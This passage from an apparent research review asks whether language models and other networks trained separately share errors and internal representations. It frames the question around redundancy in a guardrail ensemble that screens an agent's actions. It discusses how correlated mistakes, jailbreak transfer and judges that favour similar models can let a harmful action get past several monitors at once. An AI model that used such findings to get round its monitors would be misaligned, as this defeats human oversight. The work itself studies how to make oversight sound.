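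Juneja and colleagues found the groups by measuring loss on ordinary data, without using the harder test. This is promising for safety because a developer might be able to tell that two networks work differently before knowing which inputs will expose the difference. However, the networks all started from one pre-trained model. Networks trained from scratch generally have ridges of higher loss between them, so finding one would reveal much less.

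The valley a run ends up in is largely determined during the chaotic phase that Kwok and colleagues found at the start of training. In small image networks, changing a single weight at the very start was enough to separate two otherwise identical runs. By 0.5% of the way through training, disturbances of the same size had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large ones, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect. A developer could save money by splitting one run into three partway through, but the three networks would probably end up in the same valley.

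Fine-tuning, which starts from pre-trained weights, is generally more stable than training from scratch. But Kwok and colleagues found cases with both BERT and OLMo, an open language model, in which longer pre-training made fine-tuning more sensitive to small disturbances.

The training recipe also affects how much the initial weights matter. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall scale of the initial weights in small image networks. With a simple optimiser that took small steps, average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every version fitted the training data almost perfectly. The range was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and zero with a well-tuned standard recipe. Good recipes may therefore remove some seed-dependent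 failures. But Das and colleagues compared average accuracy, and the BERT experiments show that networks with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes.

### Language models pre-trained from scratch

Pre-training a language model repeatedly is expensive, so for a long time few people did it. *PolyPythias* covers 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same collection of English text. Most of the results varied little between seeds. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was similar across seeds, and the runs went through the same phases at about the same times.

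The only exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped. Their weight statistics had departed from the usual pattern long before the accuracy drop. Seed-dependent failures like this do little harm, because a developer would notice the spike and discard the run.

The models agreed on individual questions much less than their similar scores might suggest. *PolyPythias* measures agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Between seeds, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four equally popular options, this would mean that two models gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small often guess, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.

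Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size to follow the differences through training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p and q are the probabilities from two models in the same context, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

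KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)],

where the sum covers all tokens. It is zero if the models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and thousands of contexts, and found four phases:

- Until about step 16 of roughly 143,000, all models treat every token as about equally likely, and the divergence hardly changes.
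- From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is and quickly become more alike.
- From step 256 to about 2,000, they begin to use the context, each in its own way, and quickly become less alike.
- After that, they slowly become more alike again. The larger the model, the faster this happens, and the smallest models end up about as far apart as they began.

The models' predictions improved throughout, even as they became less similar to one another. They were most similar when the models had learned little beyond word frequencies, because they were all wrong in the same way. Close agreement between separately trained models can therefore be a sign that none of them has learned much.

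The last phase also varied with the type of word. The models came to agree well on common words and function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they ended training further apart than they had been with random weights. This is encouraging for redundancy, because separate runs differ most where the training data constrain them least. But if models continue to grow more alike as they get larger, a new seed will add less and less diversity.

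In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) put these differences on the same scale as other differences between language models by comparing the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts.

| What differs between two language models | Typical divergence, in bits per byte of text |
|---|---|
| Random seed (410 million weights) | about 0.1 |
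| Size, within one family | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning (before and after) | 0.40 |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits (before and after) | 0.44 |
| Any two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Any two models | 2.2 |

By this measure, a new seed changes a model less than compressing its weights does. The comparison is loose because the rows come from different sets of models and Kishino and colleagues left out the two outlier runs. The measure also averages over ordinary text. The BERT networks would have looked almost identical on such an average, because they differed mainly on a few unusual kinds of sentence.

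### Do biases come from pre-training or fine-tuning?

A developer who can't afford to repeat pre-training can still fine-tune one base model with several seeds or on several datasets. Whether this helps depends on where the unwanted behaviour comes from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigated this for 32 cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. One is anchoring, where a model that has just read "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" may choose a higher figure than one that has read only a neutral question. The bias score is the normalised difference between the two answers.

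Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo with 7 billion weights and T5 with 11 billion, on each of two sets of instructions, using three seeds for each combination. The seed had a moderate effect, slightly larger on the models' biases than on a test of factual knowledge. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and clear with another. Averaging over the seeds gave a more stable pattern.

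They then used the silhouette score to test whether the networks' biases grouped more by base model or by instructions. The score is near 1 if the groups are clearly separate and near 0 if they overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104 and grouping by instructions gave 0.028. Neither grouping was sharp, but the base model clearly mattered more. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

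This suggests that new instructions or a new fine-tuning seed will remove only a small part of what three networks have in common. It doesn't show that the training data determines the biases, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training data, and Itzhak and colleagues had only one pre-training run of each. A second run of OLMo with a new seed might have had different biases.

D'Amour and colleagues provide limited evidence from five BERT pre-training runs that differed only in their seed. The strength of gender stereotypes varied systematically between runs, so at least that bias depended partly on the seed. Chang and colleagues cite research on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed ordinary task predictions more than a new pre-training seed did. In their own experiments, however, the pre-training run had the most influence on which jailbreaks worked.

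### Which properties survive a change of seed?

Overall accuracy is usually stable, and often more stable than test results suggest. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT, whose error rates on one test had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. Most of this variation came from the limited set of test questions, and the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar questions was only 0.21 points. For the larger version of BERT, that estimate was 2.08 points, so some training recipes do produce models whose underlying accuracy differs from run to run.

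The course of training, the predictions of common words and a core of shared mistakes also seem stable. Answers to individual questions, predictions of rare words, the strength of some biases and the choice between shortcuts can all change with the seed. For the guardrail, three models trained with the same recipe would therefore catch some of each other's failures on unfamiliar actions, but the developer could not tell how many from similar scores on ordinary tests.

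Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks. Itzhak and colleagues used larger ones but repeated only the fine-tuning. Pre-training of larger models has been repeated in only a few cases, with mixed results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, in which accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly with the seed, even when the order of the data stayed the same. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, was fairly stable, as was the models' ability to predict text.

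*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a training method on a model with 3 billion weights, using three seeds. In each category of practical task, the method either helped with all three seeds or hurt with all three, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *PolyPythias* mentions a set of ten runs at 7 billion weights whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. Today's leading models are far larger, and so expensive to train that developers have little reason to repeat a run just to see what changes.

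## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

To get more variety than new random seeds provide, a developer can build the guardrail with networks from three different companies, each with its own data, architecture and post-training. Models from different companies still share many of their mistakes, though how many depends partly on how researchers count them.

### Why agreement alone is misleading

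Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, with independent errors. Both will be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, so they have the same result, right or wrong, on about 82%. Two independent models that are each right half the time have the same result on only about 50%. The accurate pair looks more alike, although errors are independent in both pairs.

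Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency, which they used to compare image networks with people. If c_obs is the observed share of questions with the same result, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies, then

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Error consistency is 0 if the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, 1 if the models always fail on the same questions, and negative if they tend to fail on different questions. Suppose the two models above are both wrong on 60 questions instead of 10. They are then both right on 860, and their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

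Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answer a model gives, so two models that are always wrong in different ways score 1. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. If our two models do so on 45 of their 60 joint errors, they agree 75% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked wrong options at random. This measure doesn't account for how often the models err together, so a pair with only 10 joint errors could score 100%.

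*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as error consistency but treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Our models choose the same option on 860 + 45 = 905 questions, and independent models would do so on about 813, so CAPA is (0.905 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.49. If they had chosen different options whenever both were wrong, CAPA would have been 0.25, while error consistency would have stayed at 0.56. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to the options. Two models that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions then count as almost identical, although their top answers differ.

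Two guardrails that only answer "safe" or "harmful" always give the same answer when both are wrong, so CAPA reduces to error consistency if it uses only their verdicts. A developer should also calculate error consistency for dangerous actions alone, because including harmless ones mixes missed dangers with false alarms.

### More accurate models share more of their errors

Kim and colleagues compared the recorded answers of 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

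Models from different companies can be very similar. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Agreement this close is hard to explain without some common origin or a mistake in the records.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributes to their agreement when both err. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm, where sharing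 a developer added only 2.2.

Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and Mamba models, which have a different architecture, were not a clear exception.

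These models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers than between models from the same developer. The average correlation was 0.46 versus 0.53 on a mixture of standard tests, and 0.38 versus 0.40 on a harder test.

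*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations among models judging which of two responses is better. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among several versions of Gemini. A leading model and a weaker model with downloadable weights had a correlation of only 0.07. The experiment does not identify the cause, but it suggests that a weaker model may sometimes be a more useful addition to an ensemble than a second leading one. Six leading judges with an average correlation of 0.44 were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges.

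Whether shared errors make an ensemble fail depends on how it combines answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote discards a lone correct answer, but a guardrail that lets any one network block an action can benefit from it.

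Multiple-choice tests can make this benefit look larger than it is. Fifty models that guess at random among four options will all be wrong on fewer than one question in a million, so at least one is nearly always right by luck. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without options. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong without options, and none with them. Chen also found that 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems were solved by none of the 67 models tested, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

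### Models judging other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. A judge without an answer key must rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company as the judge.

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favor models similar to themselves, beyond any preference for models from the same company. They gave 39 models the same questions in multiple-choice and free-form versions. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to a judge's. Nine judge models graded the free-form answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's,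 although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to its own. Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The study did not vary similarity experimentally, so it does not prove that similarity causes the favouritism.

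The agent therefore counts as another member of the guardrail ensemble. If the agent proposes a harmful command because of a misconception, a guardrail network with the same misconception will approve it. Three guardrail networks that differ from one another may still all resemble the agent.

### Thirty estimates that hardly beat one

Unlike multiple-choice answers, numerical estimates can be wrong by different amounts and in different directions, so their errors may cancel out. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered most questions about 350 times.

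They measured error in powers of ten. An estimate of 100 million has an error of +2 if the truth is 1 million, and an estimate of 10,000 has an error of −2. They split the error of draw k on question j into three parts:

error = μ + c_j + u_jk.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c_j is the additional error shared by all its draws on question j, and u_jk is the remaining error specific to draw k. If A is the variance of c_j across questions and B is the average variance of u_jk, the share of variance common to all draws is A / (A + B). For the median model, this share was 0.906.

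Averaging draws reduces only the scatter among them. Teams of 30 draws from one model had a median error 1.7% lower than a single draw, and the largest reduction was 5.4%. Draws that were independent and centred on the truth would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. By the formula for the effective number of members, the 30 draws were equivalent to 1.10 independent draws.

On a given question, whether one draw was above the model's usual estimate was practically unrelated to whether the next one was, but the draws scattered around the same wrong number. A developer who checks only that repeated answers vary independently would therefore miss this shared error. Making the sampling more random in four models increased the spread of the answers more than fourfold but changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

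Different models also tended to be wrong in the same direction. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 such answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than models from different families. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically around 2 million, but this trend explained only about 17% of the variance shared by a model's draws. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, the average errors of different models still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

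They also combined different models into teams. Among five models of similar accuracy, a mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams that each used only one of the five. This is about four times the gain from asking one model five times. Yet the mixed team was not significantly better than a team made up only of its best member. None of 4,928 possible mixtures significantly beat a team made up only of the most accurate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A five-model team's performance depended almost entirely on the average accuracy of its members and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. The models' average errors ranged widely, from 1.7 to 2.9 powers of ten, so it is natural that accuracy dominated. The result might be different for models that are equally good.

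Debate made copies of a model agree but barely improved their accuracy. Five copies answered, saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. The spread of their estimates fell by 93%, and with most of the models, at least three of the five copies ended with exactly the same number on at least half the questions. Their shared error barely changed. The debating teams' error was 2.1% lower than a single answer's, but debate used fifteen times as much computation. In a second experiment, copies that revised their own answers without seeing any others improved at least as much. This is a reason for a guardrail to record each network's verdict before it sees the others', because unanimity afterwards may only reflect copying.

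These models were fairly small and wrote short answers without extended reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning made a larger share of a model's error random, so repeated sampling may help current leading models more than it helped these.

### Three forecasters and one set of outcomes

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. When Spiro excluded the 27% of questions whose answers might have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.78. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters and describes the three models as effectively a single oracle with noise.

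This conclusion is too strong, because of how Spiro defines an error. It is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Imagine forecasters who know nothing and give 50% on every question, plus or minus some random noise of their own. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and half the outcomes are "yes", the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

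0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86,

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 that of the noise. Their forecasts are unrelated, yet their errors are more correlated than the three models' were. The human figures come from earlier research, so they are a fair comparison only if that research measured errors on yes-or-no events in the same way.

Other results in the study are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Much of their error was also avoidable, since the Metaculus community's average squared error was about half theirs, although the community could follow the news while the questions were open.

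### What could make them fail together?

Models trained on much the same text may pick up the same misconceptions. But models could also be marked wrong on the same questions because the questions are hard for everyone, some wrong options are tempting, or the answer key is wrong and the models are right. The table shows which of these last three causes could explain each result without shared training text.

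| Result | Hard questions | Tempting wrong options | Faulty answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option when both err (Kim and colleagues) | No, if models guess at random on hard questions | Yes | Unlikely for most pairs |
| Similarity rises with accuracy (Goel and colleagues) | Unlikely | Yes | Possibly |
| Fermi errors in the same direction (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | No, if models err in random directions on hard questions | No, there are no options | No |
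| Correlated forecasting errors (Spiro) | Yes, if the events are unpredictable | No, there are no options | Unlikely |

Difficulty explains why models fail on the same questions but not why they give the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions made models only slightly more similar. But shared failures harm a guardrail just as much when difficulty causes them, as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

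Tempting wrong options are a more serious rival explanation, because both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues calculate chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally attractive. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) shows that they are not. In its tests, 22 models answered the same questions with different sets of wrong options. About 29% of the errors a model made with popular wrong options were on questions it answered correctly when every wrong option was less popular than the right one.

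*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* accounts for the fact that some wrong options are more tempting than others. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. The pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than this baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.09 to 0.17 in different groups of pairs. Tempting options alone therefore don't explain the shared errors. However, the baseline assumes that whether one model gets a question wrong is unrelated to whether the other does, so hard questions may account for some of the excess.

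On multiple-choice questions, two models that both favour "A" when guessing will share wrong answers without sharing any belief. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond differences in overall skill. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for such preferences when comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions. The main comparison had only 12 joint errors, so the result was not statistically significant.

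When an answer key is wrong, models that give the same correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Such questions would have to make up 40% of all joint errors to raise agreement from 33% to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. That is implausible for average models, which make many real mistakes. It is more plausible for very accurate models, which are marked wrong on nearly every question with a faulty key but make few other errors. Faulty keys could therefore contribute to the finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

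To check their answer key, Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models roughly agreed but were far from the official answer, and found 29 out of 529. The models were right on the four they could verify, and most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the models' shared error by only 5.3%.

Shared text could explain every result in the table, but none of these studies tests this directly. Spiro provides suggestive evidence. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' errors followed a pattern across five subject areas that correlated at 0.87 with the models' later pattern, as one would expect if models learn human biases from human writing. But the correlation is based on only five points, and both sets of errors are measured against the same outcomes.

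Models can also make the same mistakes by answering a slightly different question from the one asked. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude and Gemini models how strongly various features affect an outcome when the other features stay the same. Their errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, companies and rewordings of the question, and the average of 20 draws was no more accurate than one. Much of the error arose because the models gave the effect of each feature without holding the others constant. For example, houses with more rooms cost more mainly because they are bigger, so an extra room adds much less value if the size stays the same.

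*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, when grading, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model. Possible causes include overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and shared training, but the data are not enough to tell these apart. A guardrail that uses several networks could fail in a similar way if they all assess whether an action is usually harmful instead of whether it is harmful in the specific case.

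To isolate the effect of shared text, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different text and compare their mistakes. Chang and colleagues came close to this in their jailbreak experiment, where new pre-training data reduced the agreement between small models only slightly more than a new seed alone did. Either the text matters less than people suppose, or models learn much the same things from two large samples of ordinary text.

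## Do separately trained networks form the same internal representations?

Shared mistakes would be easier to explain if separately trained networks encoded their inputs similarly. For example, if three guardrail networks all represent a fraudulent payment much like ordinary ones, all three may well approve it. Many researchers now believe that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, but the evidence depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

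### How can we compare two encodings?

A layer's representation of an input is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The lists of two networks can't usefully be compared number by number. One may have 2,000 numbers and the other 4,000, and even in networks of equal size, unit 17 of one has no special connection to unit 17 of the other. One network's points might also be a rotated or enlarged copy of the other's, with different coordinates but the same arrangement. Researchers therefore feed the same inputs to both networks and check whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

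Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap does this by comparing lists of neighbours. For each of n inputs, we find the k nearest other inputs in network A and in network B, and calculate what share of them the two networks have in common. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of input i, then

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Suppose two guardrail networks encode each of five actions as a single number, and k is 2.

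| Action | Position in A | Nearest two in A | Position in B | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | 1 | copy, delete | 90 | copy, supplier | 1 |
| Copy a log | 2 | read, delete | 70 | read, supplier | 1 |
| Delete a log | 4 | copy, read | 25 | supplier, stranger | 0 |
| Pay a supplier | 9 | stranger, delete | 40 | delete, copy | 1 |
| Pay a stranger | 11 | supplier, delete | 5 | delete, supplier | 2 |

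Network A groups the actions by type, and network B arranges them roughly by risk. They share 5 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.5. That is no better than chance, which would also give k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, chance would give only 0.01, so an overlap of 0.5 would be far above chance.

The overlap does not measure distances. If network A put the two payments at 900 and 1,100 instead of 9 and 11, every list of neighbours would stay the same.

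Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes distances into account. We first subtract each network's average representation from all its representations. The similarity K(i, j) of two inputs is then the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, which is large and positive if both inputs lie far from the average in the same direction. CKA compares the two networks' tables of similarities:

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √[Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²],

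where each sum covers all pairs of inputs. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The two guardrail networks score 0.69, although their neighbours agree no more than chance predicts, mainly because both put "read a log" and "pay a stranger" at opposite ends. Moving the payments to 900 and 1,100 lowers the score to 0.45. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, and a few very large activations can dominate it.

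Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer that translates between them, then measure how well the combination performs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes 2015 experiments in which Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places. The combination performed well, and early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Stitching ignores whatever the translating layer discards or rearranges. Good performance shows that the second network can use the first network's information, but the first may have used it quite differently.

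### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. The networks are like the prisoners, and images and text are like shadows of the same world.

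Huh and colleagues drew their first evidence from 78 image networks with various architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the networks by how many of a set of visual tasks each could do, and measured the neighbour overlap within each group. The most capable networks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed more from one another.

Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models. They gave the image networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the pictures' captions, then checked whether pictures that were neighbours in an image network had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it resembled the image networks. Language models that resembled a leading image network more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

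Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

- **Many tasks.** Each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a thousand tasks than ten.
- **Large capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Two large networks with different architectures may both find it where two small ones would settle for different approximations.
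- **Bias towards simplicity.** Huh and colleagues argue that the soft preference for simple solutions, which Wilson also describes, grows with the size of the network and so narrows the range of likely representations.

They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. In this world, every event produces exactly one image and exactly one description, and networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together. At the end of training, the similarity between observations a and b equals

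log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))],

apart from a constant. It is positive if a and b occur together more often than chance predicts. Because images and descriptions correspond one to one, they have the same co-occurrence statistics, so both kinds of network end up with the same similarities.

Real observations lose information. Huh and colleagues point out that a description can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily express a belief in free speech. When they gave language models more detailed captions, the models' representations overlapped more with those of image networks, as the theory would predict.

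*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) offers some theoretical support for the role of simplicity. A transducer is a mathematical model of a system whose hidden states determine how it responds to each action. Transducers with the same behaviour can have internal structures that do not map onto each other even approximately. But among the smallest possible linear transducers, those with nearly the same behaviour all map approximately onto a common one, provided that the behaviour has a finite linear description. Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found such linear transducers inside modern networks.

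All three proposed causes would also tend to produce failures that are determined by the training data. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their training data less, but to reflect them more accurately. If so, three large guardrail networks trained on similarly biased data would have much the same bias.

### How strong is the evidence?

The highest overlap between a language model and an image network was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours. This is far above the chance level of about 0.01, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the networks.

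The result also depends on the test data. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's captions and pictures contain very similar information by design, unlike most of what we see and read. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a representation depends on both the network and the input, so convergence between networks probably doesn't fully explain why their representations are similar.

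Other critics accept the similarity but question what it means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the co-occurrence statistics in the idealised proof are not a representation, so representations cannot converge to them. For redundancy, it matters whether the networks are converging on the truth, because their shared errors should then disappear as they improve. If they are only learning the same structure from similar data, they may also share the data's errors.

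Scientific models have produced similar results. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* reports that MIT researchers found similar representations in 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven separately developed models of how atoms interact organise atomic environments in similar ways, and that researchers could stitch parts of their representations together. These models all describe matter that obeys the same physical laws, which favours convergence.

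### What survives a correction for chance?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike than smaller ones even if their representations are unrelated. One reason is width. The CKA of two unrelated representations should be near zero, but it rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs, because more units produce more accidental correlations. In the comparisons between language and vision, some layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs.

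The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and found the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

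(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models. Before calibration, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart the inputs are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

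*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison mixes two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the inputs using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counts how many links two networks share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than chance predicts, and the overlap generally rose with capability. The new measure and neighbour overlap ranked the pairs almost identically (correlation 0.968), so convergence is not limited to close neighbours.

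You et al. also tested whether distances agree. They gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its distance or length differed between the networks, after adjusting for overall scale. A parameter τ sets how strict the comparison is.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Link overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
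| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The strictest row gives almost no credit when distances differ by 10%, so the drop to about 6% is less dramatic than it sounds. The neighbour figures are roughly what we would expect if the distances differed by 15% to 20% on average. Whether this is close agreement depends on how much distances vary to begin with, and in spaces with thousands of dimensions they often vary little. The better evidence against convergence of distances is that more capable models stood out less clearly as the comparison became stricter.

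Agreement on which actions are similar could still matter for a guardrail, even if the networks disagree on exact distances. A network that has never seen a particular action will tend to treat it like similar actions it has seen, so three networks that agree on which actions are similar are more likely to make the same mistake about the new one. However, these experiments compared language models with image networks, not with other language models, and did not measure errors.

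### Are untrained networks more alike than trained ones?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average representational similarity (CKA) was 0.612 between 14 trained models and 0.864 between models with the same architectures but random weights. Usama and Chang concluded that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes networks less similar.

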